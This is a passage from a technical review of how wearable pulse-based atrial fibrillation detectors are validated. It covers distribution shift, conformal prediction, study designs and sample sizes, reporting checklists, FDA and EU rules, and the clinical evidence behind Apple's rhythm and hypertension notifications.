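A team can try to correct for a shift as well as measure its effect. Domain adaptation changes new data to resemble the training data, or changes the model so that the difference matters less. In *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis*, Bench (2026) tested this on DeepBeat by adding random noise to the test signals, removing it with a second network, and passing the cleaned signals to an already trained atrial fibrillation classifier.

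| Test signals | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 |
| With added noise | 0.75 |
| After noise removal | 0.80 |
| After noise removal, least uncertain 75% only | 0.85 |

Removing noise recovered over half of the loss. The final 0.85 excludes the quarter of windows on which the classifier was least certain, so it is not a full recovery.

The second network learned from pairs of signals, each made up of a clean signal and the same signal with noise added. No such pairs exist for the difference between a sleeping volunteer and a hospital patient. A team could instead adjust all the patients' signals until their distribution matched the volunteers'. But if most of the patients' signals contain atrial fibrillation (AF) and none of the volunteers' do, this might remove the signs of AF. The added noise also left DeepBeat's link between cohort and label intact, as in Bench's study of the consequences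 of wrong predictions.

Bench measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the classifier gives AF a probability of 50% and lowest when the probability is close to 0% or 100%. High entropy was generally a useful warning. But in the group of windows with the lowest entropy, the classifier missed every case of AF, whether the signals were original, noisy or cleaned. Discarding uncertain windows would not remove these mistakes.

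### When conformal prediction loses its guarantee

Conformal prediction seems to offer something stronger. For each window it returns a set of plausible labels, which can be "AF", "no AF", both or neither, and it guarantees how often the set contains the true label. Harris and colleagues give the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where α is the error rate the user accepts and n is the number of labelled windows set aside for calibration.

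Suppose α is 10% and n is 99. The team scores each calibration window as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label, so worse predictions score higher. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as the cut-off. For a new window, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new window comes from the same distribution as the calibration windows, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

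This argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new window with any calibration window would not change the probabilities. A distribution shift breaks that condition. Suppose 80% of the calibration windows come from sleep, and the prediction set contains the true label for 95% of sleeping windows and 70% of waking ones. Average coverage is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the guaranteed level. In daily life, with a third of windows from sleep, it would be about 78%. Exchangeability can fail even if activity doesn't change, for example if all the calibration windows come from a few people and the new one comes from someone else.

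Sološenko and colleagues simulated movement and found that the warnings from conformal prediction can fail badly when the method is calibrated on undisturbed signals. When the sensor slipped for 12 seconds, the network that used the raw signal missed 60% of the AF, but conformal prediction marked only 6% of the windows as uncertain. Across all the disturbances, discarding the uncertain windows removed 6 to 12% of this network's false alarms, a far smaller share than for the interval-based detector.

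The reliability of other uncertainty estimates also varies between datasets. QUMPHY trained models to estimate blood pressure from PPG on one dataset and tested them on four others. The stated uncertainties matched the real errors better on the new datasets than on the original one, though the size of the improvement varied widely. The researchers might have expected the opposite. Checking uncertainties on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to their reliability on the next.

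Sološenko and colleagues suggest correcting for the shift with weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration windows that resemble the new data. With the right weights, this can restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs has changed but the same input still indicates the same diagnosis. A team needs recordings from the new setting to estimate the weights, but those recordings need no labels. The calibration data must also cover every condition that occurs in use, so weighting cannot make up for having no recordings of atrial fibrillation during sleep.

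## Study designs that reduce the risk

To measure how well a detector works on atrial fibrillation (AF) during sleep, a team has to record people who are asleep and in AF, because weighting cannot replace missing recordings. In the cheapest study designs, cases and non-cases differ in nearly every respect. The most reliable designs recruit everyone by the same rule and give everyone an ECG, but AF is rare enough that such a study may need thousands of participants.

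### Separate recruitment and matched controls

A two-gate study can take its AF recordings from one source and its non-AF recordings from another. For example, *A Comprehensive Inference-Time Augmentation Framework in Physiological Signals* (2026) screened 47 public datasets, kept 17, and obtained about 4,500 hours of non-AF pulse signal without recruiting anyone. To keep AF out, it excluded recordings from intensive care, surgery and stroke patients, and any dataset that mentioned cardiovascular disease. This makes the non-AF labels more reliable, but it also removes the people without AF who most resemble AF patients. The recordings could still be useful for training, but in a test set the label would correlate with illness, age, sensor and activity.

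Matched controls remove some of these differences. Sološenko and colleagues trained their detectors on 15 patients with AF and 19 without it, all recovering from a heart attack at the same Lithuanian rehabilitation hospital. Everyone wore the same wrist device, which also recorded an ECG, for about 21 hours, including guided exercise. Average body mass index was almost identical in the two groups, but the AF patients were older, at 73 against 67.5 years. If ages in each group are normally distributed, a model that used only age would have an AUC of about 0.66, compared with the 0.76 estimated earlier for DeepBeat.

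Matching takes more work because the team has to find people with the same illness, in the same place, who do not have AF. It also leaves any differences that nobody thought to match, such as the use of drugs that slow the heart. With groups of 15 and 19 people, some differences will arise by chance.

A team can also deliberately recruit controls who are hard to tell apart from patients. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* tested the DoubleCheck-AF device on 121 patients with AF, 95 in stable sinus rhythm, and 128 in sinus rhythm with frequent premature beats. The last group had a median of 6.2 premature beats a minute, and in almost a quarter of them, every second or third beat was sometimes premature. These controls make the test much harder than healthy volunteers would. But people with frequent premature beats made up 57% of the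 controls, far more than in the general population, so a specificity averaged over all the controls would not apply to the public. The team also excluded 91 of the 435 patients assessed, mostly for missing or poor signals.

### Both rhythms from the same person

Age, sex, skin tone and long-term illness cannot explain a difference between two recordings of the same person. Liao and colleagues recorded each patient in both AF and normal rhythm, for at least 20 minutes each, during cardioversion or ablation (a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop AF). Two heart rhythm specialists noted when each rhythm began and ended. This design is fairly cheap because the patient is already in hospital with an ECG attached. It does not solve the problems described for the Jawbone study: people lie still, sedation may affect one rhythm more than the other, and AF usually comes first.

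A second visit would reduce these problems. The team could record patients in AF some days before cardioversion, while they sat, walked and washed dishes, and repeat the same routine at the same hour several weeks afterwards, when the effects of sedation and the shock would have worn off. Some patients would be back in AF at the second visit and would be useful controls. If the detector's output fell in them as well, something other than the rhythm would have changed.

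People with intermittent AF provide data in both rhythms without any procedure, with sinus rhythm before and after each episode. In addition to public data, the 2026 inference-time augmentation study used recordings from three people who had recently had a stroke. Each wore a smartwatch and an ECG patch for about 680 hours. They spent 2%, 6% and 15% of that time in AF, which provided 13, 41 and 104 hours of AF and far more sinus rhythm from the same wrists. This design requires about a month of wear per person, and three people are too few to estimate how the detector would work in others.

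### Crossing rhythm with activity

Even in one person, atrial fibrillation (AF) and sinus rhythm may occur during different activities. For example, someone whose episodes start at night will provide AF recordings mainly from sleep. A crossed design includes recordings of every combination of rhythm and activity, preferably from many people.

The imaginary sleep detector from the Jawbone section shows why this matters. It flags anyone who is awake. Suppose that the same share s of AF time and of sinus rhythm time comes from sleep. The detector puts a pair of moments in the right order if the person in AF is awake and the person in sinus rhythm is asleep, which happens in (1 − s)s of pairs. It ties if both are awake or both are asleep. Its AUC is therefore

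s(1 − s) + ½[s² + (1 − s)²] = ½,

whatever the value of s. On the 2018 test set, the same detector had an AUC of 0.946.

Väliaho and colleagues came close to a crossed design by recording both groups of patients day and night, so a model could not infer the diagnosis from the time of day. However, the two rhythms mainly came from different people, and everyone was in hospital.

The team has to decide which activity states to include before the study starts. *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2023) recommends first naming the target scenarios, such as sleep, sitting and exercise, and justifying each. The paper also reproduces recordings in which the pulse wave changes shape over about 20 minutes of recovery from hard exercise, and over about 30 minutes as a person falls asleep. A study that recorded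 only settled sleep and steady exercise would miss these transitions.

Each added activity state means more data to collect. Two heart rhythms and four states make eight combinations, and some, such as atrial fibrillation during exercise, may be hard to find. A short supervised routine can fill some of the gaps, though people move less naturally when they are being watched.

### One rule for everyone

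In a one-gate study of a screening watch, researchers could invite every tenth person over 65 on a medical practice's list. All participants would wear the watch and an ECG monitor, and the researchers would learn only afterwards who had atrial fibrillation.

This design removes most of the artificial differences between cases and non-cases. People with AF will still be older on average, but only by as much as they are in ordinary life. Because everyone has an ECG, the study avoids partial verification and can measure sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) directly. However, people who agree to take part may be healthier than those who refuse, and participants may take the watch off at times when it would have worked badly. The results may not apply in other countries or to later watch models.

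A nested case-control study saves money within such a cohort. The team first gives everyone the reference standard to find out who has the disease, then runs the new test on everyone with the disease but only on a random sample of those without it.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, demonstrated this with 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Ultrasound found a clot in 289 of them. A blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 271 of these patients and in 621 of the other 1,006, so its PPV was 271/892, or 30%. The researchers then drew samples that contained all 289 cases and 289 of the others. In an average sample, the test was abnormal in 178 of the controls, which at face value gives a PPV of 271/449, or 60%. But each control represents 1,006/289 = 3.48 people, and the correct calculation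 is

271 / (271 + 3.48 × 178) = 0.30.

The weight can be calculated only because the controls came from a cohort of known size. In an ordinary case-control study, nobody knows how many people each control represents, so the PPV cannot be calculated. The nested study gives the same estimate as the full cohort on average, but with more random error.

A nested design saves little money in studies of AF watches, because it saves only on the new test, and running an algorithm on stored pulse signals costs almost nothing. Most of the expense is in having experts read the ECGs. A team could reduce it by having them read only a random sample of the ECG hours in which neither the watch nor an automatic ECG detector had found AF, and weighting those hours in the same way. The team would have to fix the sampling fractions in advance, and a single missed episode in the sample would carry a large weight.

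### TriggersAF, a week of ordinary life

TriggersAF, the week-long Vilnius dataset from the first section, comes closer to these designs than most existing data. Harris and colleagues report that it includes 85 men and 48 women with paroxysmal AF, with an average age of 58. Nobody knew at recruitment who would have an episode that week, so the 45 people who had AF and the 88 who did not were recruited in the same way. Recordings from the 45 also contain both AF and non-AF rhythms, by day and by night, during everyday activities.

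There were 307 episodes during the week. Harris and colleagues report a mean of 10 episodes per patient, with a standard deviation of 19. That mean is inconsistent with 45 patients, since 307/45 is 6.8, but a standard deviation so much larger than the mean indicates that a few patients had a large share of the episodes. A sensitivity calculated per episode would mostly describe those patients.

Pluščiauskaitė and Petrėnas report different counts from the same project in *Investigation of the Relational Strength Between Suspected Atrial Fibrillation Triggers*. Of the 182 patients with paroxysmal AF they recruited, only 33 (18%) had an episode during the week, compared with 34% in TriggersAF. They also found that a pulse-based detector nearly always underestimated the time patients spent in AF, because patients took the wrist device off and the signal was sometimes poor. Researchers running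 a study in daily life therefore have to plan for missing some of the AF that occurs.

Unsynchronised devices can also cause labelling errors. An earlier release covers eight patients, recorded first in hospital and then at home. In *Long-term electrocardiogram and wrist-based photoplethysmogram recordings with annotated atrial fibrillation episodes*, Bacevičius, Abramikas and colleagues warn that its wrist and ECG devices were not synchronised and that the wrist device's clock may drift. If the two are one minute apart, a fifth of a five-minute AF episode gets the label "no AF", and a minute of sinus rhythm gets the label "AF". The same error hardly matters for a ten-hour episode. Users can align the signals by matching heart rate, and anyone using the larger dataset should check whether it needs this.

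The main limitation of TriggersAF is that it includes no one without a diagnosis of AF. The 88 patients without an episode are excellent controls for a study of patients, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how often a watch would raise false alarms among the general public. All the patients came from one hospital, and their average age was 58, below the age of 65 at which European guidelines recommend opportunistic screening.

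### The 2018 comparison, redesigned

A better version of the Jawbone study could use the registers of several medical practices to recruit 170 people with known intermittent AF, 100 with frequent premature beats and 300 with no known arrhythmia, with a similar spread of ages in each group. The team would also record how many people on the registers belonged to each group, because the analysis needs those totals. Registers may not list premature beats reliably, so the practices would have to search the results of earlier ECG monitoring.

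Everyone would wear the same models of watch and ECG patch at home for seven days and nights. Participants would see the same demonstration, then fasten their own straps. They would note when they went to bed and got up, and charge the watch at a different hour each day so that the gaps in the data did not always fall during the same activity. They would tap the watch against the patch twice a day, leaving a spike in both movement recordings that lets the team align the clocks. On one day they would follow a 20-minute routine of sitting, standing, walking and housework.

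The specialists who read the ECGs would not know which group a person belonged to or what the watch had detected. They would mark AF, flutter, premature beats and unreadable stretches. For people with AF, the team would also measure how long the watch took to detect an episode after it began, as Ding, Guo and colleagues recommend.

Studies can reduce the risk by including people who wore the device incorrectly in their results. In a 2017 study of a muscle sensor for detecting seizures, the sensor detected all 29 convulsive seizures in people who wore it correctly, but only 35 of 46 (76%) across all participants. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on the device.

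With 18% of the known AF patients having an episode, about 30 people would supply AF. If they spent 6% of the week in it, like the middle one of the three stroke patients described above, and a third of all time came from sleep, the study would contain roughly these hours:

| | AF, awake | AF, asleep | No AF, awake | No AF, asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known intermittent AF | 200 | 100 | 18,800 | 9,400 |
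| Frequent premature beats | few | few | 11,200 | 5,600 |
| No known arrhythmia | few | few | 33,600 | 16,800 |

The 2018 test set had six hours of AF, none of it during sleep. Movement and non-wear would make part of the new recordings unusable, especially during the day. The team should also score the hypothetical sleep detector on the first row. If its AUC is far from 0.5, AF and sleep are still related in these patients, and the team should report accuracy separately for sleep and wakefulness.

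### How many people would a one-gate study need?

The redesigned study deliberately includes far more people with AF than a random sample would. To see why, suppose a team wants k people who have AF during the recording. If a share p of participants have intermittent AF, and a share r of those have an episode in the week, the number of participants it needs is

N = k / (p × r).

A reasonable target for k is 30. As the previous section showed, a detector that works in all of 30 people could still fail in up to 10% of others. *Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring* gives the share of people over 35 in the UK with diagnosed AF as 3%. With r at 18%, the study would need

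30 / (0.03 × 0.18) ≈ 5,600 people.

With the 34% from TriggersAF, a study would need about 2,900 people. These sample sizes would find 30 people in AF on average, but an unlucky study might find only 20. For a 90% chance of finding at least 30, a study would need about 6,900 people at the lower rate. Recording 5,600 people for seven days each would produce about 39,000 days of ECG.

The 3% also includes people who are always in AF. They would all contribute AF data, so fewer participants would be needed. But a screening watch is for people with undiagnosed AF, who are rarer. If 1% of participants had undiagnosed intermittent AF, the number needed at the lower rate would rise to about 17,000. Recording for two weeks instead of one would reduce that number, but probably by less than half, because the people who have episodes in the second week are often those who had them in the first.

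Recruiting only people with known intermittent AF would require about 170 people (30/0.18). The saving is large enough that this is usually the sensible choice for measuring sensitivity in each activity state. But known patients may have longer or more noticeable episodes than people with undiagnosed AF, and more of them take heart drugs, so sensitivity measured in them is only a proxy for sensitivity in screening.

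### Reporting an enriched study

Enrichment distorts the PPV more than any other measure. As an invented example, suppose the AI flags the numbers of people shown below in the redesigned study, and that of every 10,000 people on the registers, 300 have intermittent AF and 1,000 have frequent premature beats.

| | People in study | Flagged in study | People per 10,000 | Flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
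| AF during the week | 30 | 27 | 53 | 48 |
| Known AF, no episode | 140 | 7 | 247 | 12 |
| Frequent premature beats | 100 | 15 | 1,000 | 150 |
| No known arrhythmia | 300 | 3 | 8,700 | 87 |

In the study, 27 of the 52 flagged people had AF that week, a PPV of 52%. Across the registers, 48 of 297 flagged people would have AF, a PPV of 16%. This is the calculation Biesheuvel and colleagues used, with a different weight for each group. Each participant with no known arrhythmia represents 29 people on the registers.

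Those weights also magnify the effect of chance. Three false alarms among 300 people are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, and that uncertainty alone would allow a PPV between about 10% and 21%. A team that spends nearly all its money on finding AF patients will therefore get a fairly precise estimate of sensitivity but a very imprecise estimate of PPV.

An honest report would give the results for each group before any average, state how many people the study recruited because they had AF, and describe the 16% as a projection to a named population. It would also give the source of the population shares. Here they come from the registers, so the main uncertainty is whether the people who agreed to take part resemble those who did not. If a team recruits its patients at a specialist clinic and takes the shares from published statistics, the projection is weaker, because the clinic's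 patients may differ from other people with AF.

### Phases of testing for seizure detectors

Epilepsy research has had an agreed sequence of tests since 2018. *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices* (Beniczky and Ryvlin, 2018) classifies studies by their subjects, recordings, data analysis and reference standard, and sorts them into five phases, numbered 0 to 4. Phases 0 and 1 cover first attempts and proofs of principle, and phase 2 studies test a device built to detect seizures.

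*Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021) lists much stricter requirements for phase 3. Researchers must plan the recordings in advance, make them at several centres, and capture at least 30 seizures from at least 20 patients. The device must record continuously and detect seizures in real time, using an algorithm and cut-off chosen beforehand. Experts identify the true seizures from video, usually with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Phase 4 follows people who use the device at home.

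By 2021, few studies had reached phase 3 or 4. Of the 28 in the guideline, three met the phase 3 criteria and two were phase 4, with one counted as both. Devices in the phase 3 studies detected 90 to 96% of convulsive seizures, with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms a day. Based on this evidence, the guideline recommended validated devices for convulsive seizures but not for other types. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection*, a review of methods based on signs such as heart rate, classed only one of its 21 studies as phase 2 and none higher. Ten of the 21 trained and tested their algorithm on the same data.

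The minimum numbers are small. A device that worked in all 20 patients could still fail in up to 14% of others, by the same calculation that gives 10% for 30 people. Phase 3 studies also usually take place in hospital monitoring units, where video and EEG are available, so they cannot test a full day of ordinary movement. Phase 4 studies include daily life but lack the strong reference standard. The guideline found two phase 4 studies, one of which was a survey of 71 users. Most participants in both had severe epilepsy and intellectual disability and lived in residential care.

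AF researchers have an advantage here because patients can wear an ECG patch at home. They can combine the strict rules of phase 3 with the setting of phase 4, so they have less justification for testing only in hospital.

The phases are still in use. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* followed the phase 3 requirements and based its sample size on them. In May 2026, HealthDay's *EpiWatch app has high sensitivity for detecting tonic-clonic seizures* reported a phase 3 study of 242 people at six monitoring units. The experts who classified the seizures did not know what the device had detected.

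### Choosing the algorithm and threshold first

The phase 3 rule about the algorithm and cut-off would help in any field. If a team tries several versions on the test data and reports the best one, part of the score is luck. Suppose a team tests ten versions of an AF detector, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, on 20 people with AF. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one version would find AF in at least 19 of the 20 people. The team could then report a sensitivity of 95% or more. Versions of the same detector make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still inflate the reported sensitivity.

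One study in the 2021 guideline reported three sets of results from the same ten seizures. One method detected all ten, with 1.2 false alarms a day, and another detected nine, with 0.24 a day. Both results may be fair, but a reader given only the number of seizures detected or only the false alarm rate would not see the trade-off between them.

The US Food and Drug Administration required a "fixed-and-frozen" algorithm in the trial that *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* describes. The developers also set their targets in advance, for children and adults separately. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had to be above 70%, and there had to be fewer than two false alarms a day. Using the lower end prevents a small study from passing by luck. Detecting 18 of 20 seizures would fail, because the interval starts at 68%, while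 detecting 27 of 30 would pass, because it starts at 73%. Both are 90%. (These intervals treat every seizure as independent, which is generous if several come from the same person.)

For an AF watch, the team should lock the signal quality filter and the alert rule along with the classifier, since either can change the result as much as the classifier's threshold does. Manufacturers often update their software, so a locked version may be out of date by the time the study ends. If the team stores the raw signals, it can score the new version on the same people. But repeated scoring gradually turns the test data into training data, so it is worth keeping some participants' recordings unopened for later versions.

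### Blood pressure awake and asleep

The European Society of Hypertension's 2023 protocol defines six tests for cuffless devices, which estimate blood pressure without squeezing the arm, and in particular for those that take readings at intervals. The tests include a change in activity state.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Static | Accuracy of readings at rest |
| Device position | Whether readings stay accurate when the sensor's height changes |
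| Treatment | Whether the device tracks a fall in pressure after treatment |
| Awake/asleep | Whether it tracks the change between waking and sleep |
| Exercise | Whether it tracks a rise during exercise |
| Recalibration | Whether accuracy lasts after calibration with a cuff |

Not every device needs every test, but the range of tests prevents a device from passing on resting accuracy alone. Many cuffless blood pressure devices start from a cuff reading, and a device that only repeated that reading could look accurate while the wearer sat still. If the cuff reading was 130 mmHg and the wearer's pressure fell to 115 mmHg during sleep, the awake/asleep test would reveal an error of 15 mmHg.

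A device could pass even this test without measuring blood pressure. Blood pressure usually falls during sleep, so the device could detect sleep from lack of movement and subtract a typical amount, and its average error could be close to zero. Its readings would be wrong for people whose pressure stays high at night, which is a reason to include them and to report how much the errors vary between people as well as the average error. People who have AF while asleep serve the same purpose in studies of AF detection.

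Crossing is much easier for blood pressure, which everyone has in every state, than for AF, which a team may wait months to record during exercise. *Cuffless blood pressure monitoring devices* (2026), a statement the European Society of Cardiology published in May, also covers validation requirements. It is separate from the 2023 protocol, which a different society published.

### Claiming only the states tested

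A team that cannot collect data for every combination of rhythm and activity can still run a sound study if it narrows its claim. As Ding, Guo and colleagues point out, the Huawei study analysed the pulse only at rest, like the Apple and Fitbit studies. The Huawei watch took a measurement every ten minutes and alerted the wearer after more than ten AF results in 24 hours. All three studies support claims only about AF at rest.

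The 2018 study showed only that the network separated AF from sinus rhythm in seven cardioversion patients lying still and rarely raised an alarm in four sleeping volunteers, which is not enough to support a claim about screening the public. The redesigned study could support broader claims, but if only three of its participants were ever in AF while walking, its report should give sensitivity for sleep and rest and describe detection of AF during walking as untested.

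Writing the intended claim before recruitment also helps a company decide where to spend money. For example, a company that plans to sell a sleep tracker needs to recruit people who are in AF while they sleep, and can skip recording AF on a treadmill.

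## What reporting standards and regulators ask for

A company that writes down its intended claim before recruiting still has to persuade reviewers, journals and regulators that the evidence supports it. Most of the documents they use are voluntary. The laws are binding but contain little detail about whom to recruit or what participants should do during the recording.

### Checklists for authors and reviewers

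*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that authors should report when they study the accuracy of an AI test. Its checklist includes the intended use of the test and how it fits into clinical work. It extends a 2015 list under which authors also report where and how they recruited people, why they chose their reference standard, how severe the disease was in the cases, and what other conditions the non-cases had.

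Gotlibovych and colleagues disclosed that their patients were awake and their volunteers asleep. To follow STARD-AI, they would also have had to report the volunteers' ages and how they found them. Readers could then have judged the mismatch better, but the score would have been the same because it would still have come from comparing awake patients with sleeping volunteers.

The QUADAS tools are for people who review published studies. A reviewer using QUADAS-2, the current version until February 2026, would have marked the Jawbone study down. The questions below are slightly reworded from the QUADAS-2 checklist.

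| Question | Answer for the Jawbone study |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers avoid a case–control design? | No. All the AF came from patients and most of the sinus rhythm from volunteers. |
| Did they avoid inappropriate exclusions? | No. They left out stretches of other arrhythmias, which made the test easier. |
| Do the people and setting match the review question? | Not if the question is about screening the public. |
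| Did everyone have the same reference standard? | No. The volunteers had no ECG. |

Two changes in QUADAS-3 help with mixed cohorts. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now start by describing the ideal accuracy trial for their question, and they judge each accuracy estimate instead of the study as a whole. In the Jawbone study, they would therefore judge the specificity of 99.8% separately from the false positive rate in the patients' own sinus rhythm. The false positive rate would be rated better on bias, though it rests on only three hours of data. *QUADAS-3* (2026) also adds a domain on analysis, where reviewers can object to a confidence interval that counts each window of data as a separate person.

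The gaps a reviewer notices in a study depend largely on how they specify the ideal trial. If they specify only "adults over 65 wearing a watch at home", they may miss that the study has no recordings of AF during sleep, which they would notice at once had they specified "people with and without AF, recorded asleep and awake".

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) covers prediction models, including those that estimate whether someone has a disease now. It has one part for developing a model and another for evaluating it, each with four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Two questions from the original 2019 tool fit the Jawbone study closely. The first is whether the researchers assessed the predictors in the same way for everyone. For a network that reads the raw signal, the pulse is the predictor, and the team recorded it in sedated or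 waking patients and in sleeping volunteers. The second is whether they determined the outcome in the same way for everyone. They did not, because only the patients had an ECG.

PROBAST+AI comes closest of the three to covering a difference in activity state, though a reviewer could still read "in the same way" as "with the same device". Journals can require any of these tools, but manufacturers have no legal duty to use them.

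### Binding rules in the US and the EU

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a legal category for consumer software that analyses PPG when it authorised Apple's irregular rhythm notification. The letter (FDA, 2018) lists the "special controls", which are legal requirements for every device in the category. The FDA added them to federal regulations in *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022).

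Under these controls, clinical testing must show how the algorithm performs "under anticipated conditions of use". Bench testing must show that the device can recognise an adequate signal, and user testing must show that people understand the results and know when to seek care. The label must summarise the clinical testing and list situations where the device may perform worse than expected.

A study like Jawbone's would struggle to meet the clinical requirement because cardioversion is unlikely to count as an anticipated condition of use. Apple's label tells users to take the watch off for external defibrillation procedures, which would normally include electrical cardioversion. But the controls set no minimum sensitivity, and they don't require cases and non-cases to come from the same source or everyone to have an ECG. Whether a study with such a mismatch is accepted therefore depends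 on the judgement of FDA reviewers.

Guidance could make that judgement more predictable. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), marked "not for implementation", covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage risk over a product's life. It also recommends test data that represent the intended-use population. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The final version will still contain only nonbinding recommendations.

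The EU AI Act is more explicit about data. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. Developers must also consider the behavioural setting in which people will use the system. Sleep is plausibly part of that setting, so a company selling an all-day AF detector would find it hard to defend test data with no AF during sleep. However, an assessor who checked only the overall shares of sleep and AF could miss this gap, as in the example in the first section.

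The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment under EU device law. The version adopted in 2024 applies Article 10 to these devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the current text before planning around either date. Under both timetables, Article 10 did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

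### The evidence behind two Apple features

Apple's two notifications show how different the evidence for an authorised feature can be.

| | Irregular rhythm (2018) | Hypertension (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | Apple Heart Study participants who had already had an alert | 2,229 people with no diagnosis of hypertension |
| People analysed | 226 | 1,863 |
| Reference standard | ECG patch for up to 7 days | Home blood pressure monitor over 30 days |
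| Sensitivity | not given | 41.2% |
| Specificity | not given | 92.3% |
| PPV of a notification | 78.9% | 70.9% |
| Stated use excludes | Under-22s, people already diagnosed with AF | Under-22s, people already diagnosed with hypertension, pregnancy |

Everyone in the 2018 study entered by the same route and wore the watch in ordinary life, so the study didn't mix patients with volunteers. Two cardiologists classified each ECG strip without knowing the watch's result, and a third settled disagreements. They counted atrial flutter as AF, so the PPV covers both rhythms.

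The main endpoint was the PPV of a single irregular reading. According to the FDA's decision summary, posted by Innolitics, this was 66.6%, which missed the goal Apple had set in advance (redacted in the public copy). The FDA authorised the feature anyway. It considered the PPV of full notifications supportive, as well as the finding that 41.6% of the group had AF at some point while wearing the patch.

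Like the full Apple Heart Study, this one could not measure how much AF the watch misses. Apple's study plan included the sensitivity and specificity of single readings as additional analyses, but the FDA's summary reports neither. Apple also ran bench tests with deep breathing, car vibration, hand movements, tremor and low blood flow. The last four were meant to find causes of false positives, so they don't measure missed AF either.

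The FDA dealt with missed cases partly through the label, which warns that people with AF may not get a notification. In user testing, 36 of 37 participants said that not getting a notification would not affect their medical decisions. This is reassuring about the wording, but the test was short and took place in a simulated home. People may behave differently after two years without an alert.

Apple's 2021 study tested a newer version of the algorithm with 573 participants and measured its sensitivity. But the stated use in Innolitics' *IRNF App* still excludes anyone diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, so some of the evidence came from people the feature is not intended for.

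The hypertension study is much closer to a one-gate design. According to the FDA (2025), no participants had a previous diagnosis, and they measured their blood pressure at home whether or not the watch flagged them. The study defined hypertension as an average of at least 130 mmHg for the upper reading or 80 for the lower. About three in ten participants met that definition, so finding 30 cases would take about 100 people, compared with the 5,600 estimated earlier for intermittent AF.

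The targets were modest, at 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity according to Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA). The PMDA also published the counts, which differ slightly from the FDA's.

| | Hypertension | No hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | 243 | 100 |
| Not notified | 331 | 1,185 |
| Too little data | 15 | 68 |

The PMDA's sensitivity of 41.3% is 243/589, which counts the 15 people with too little data as missed. Its specificity of 92.2% is 1,185/1,285, which leaves out the 68 people with too little data instead of counting them as correct. Both choices lower the results slightly, whereas dropping unusable windows, as some studies do, usually raises them. Still, another 287 of the 2,229 people who enrolled do not appear in any of these counts.

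After adjustment for differences in blood pressure, sensitivity was lower in people under 60 than in older people (a ratio of 0.69), and lower in people with a body mass index of 30 or less than in heavier people (0.67). Specificity was slightly higher in the younger and lighter groups. This may be because the algorithm partly responds to signs of age and weight in the pulse. Since Apple recruited people with and without hypertension together, age is a legitimate clue, but relying on it makes the feature less useful for younger, lighter people.

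Apple also followed 187 people without hypertension through six separate 30-day periods over two years. Specificity across the six periods was 86.4%, after adjustment for differences between the two studies. If false notifications were independent, with a 92.3% chance of avoiding one in each period, only 62% of people (0.923⁶) would have avoided them in all six. The errors therefore seem to cluster in the same people, as they do for AF.

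### Can monitoring after release replace evidence before it?

Businesses argue that strict demands for evidence keep useful devices from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026) warned that a poorly calibrated framework "risks delaying patient access to beneficial tools". The Chamber accepted that a framework could be too lax as well as too strict, and its argument applies to watches as well as generative AI. If the FDA had insisted on a measured sensitivity in 2018, Apple might not have been able to release its AF notification until it had done the kind of study it submitted in 2021. Some people whose watches alerted them in those three years would have learned about their AF later, or after a stroke.

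Most of the delay occurs outside the regulator's review. The FDA received Apple's request on 9 August 2018 and granted it on 11 September, well within the 120-day legal limit. Collecting data takes longer, though enrollment in the 2018 study took less than seven months.

The compromise of releasing a device early and monitoring it can show how many alerts are wrong but not how many cases the device misses. The three large watch studies had the same limitation. Suppose 1,000 people use the hypertension feature and 300 have hypertension. At the accuracy in the FDA's summary, it would notify 124 of them and 54 of the people without hypertension. The remaining 822 people would include 176 with hypertension whom the watch's data would not identify.

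Counting notifications would not solve this. The total would fall from 178 to 116 if an update halved the sensitivity, but it would fall just as far with no change in the algorithm if the watch became popular with younger people, of whom only about 12% had hypertension. Reports of harm are also unreliable. Manufacturers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, but when someone with undetected AF has a stroke, the family may have no reason to connect it with a watch that gave no notification.

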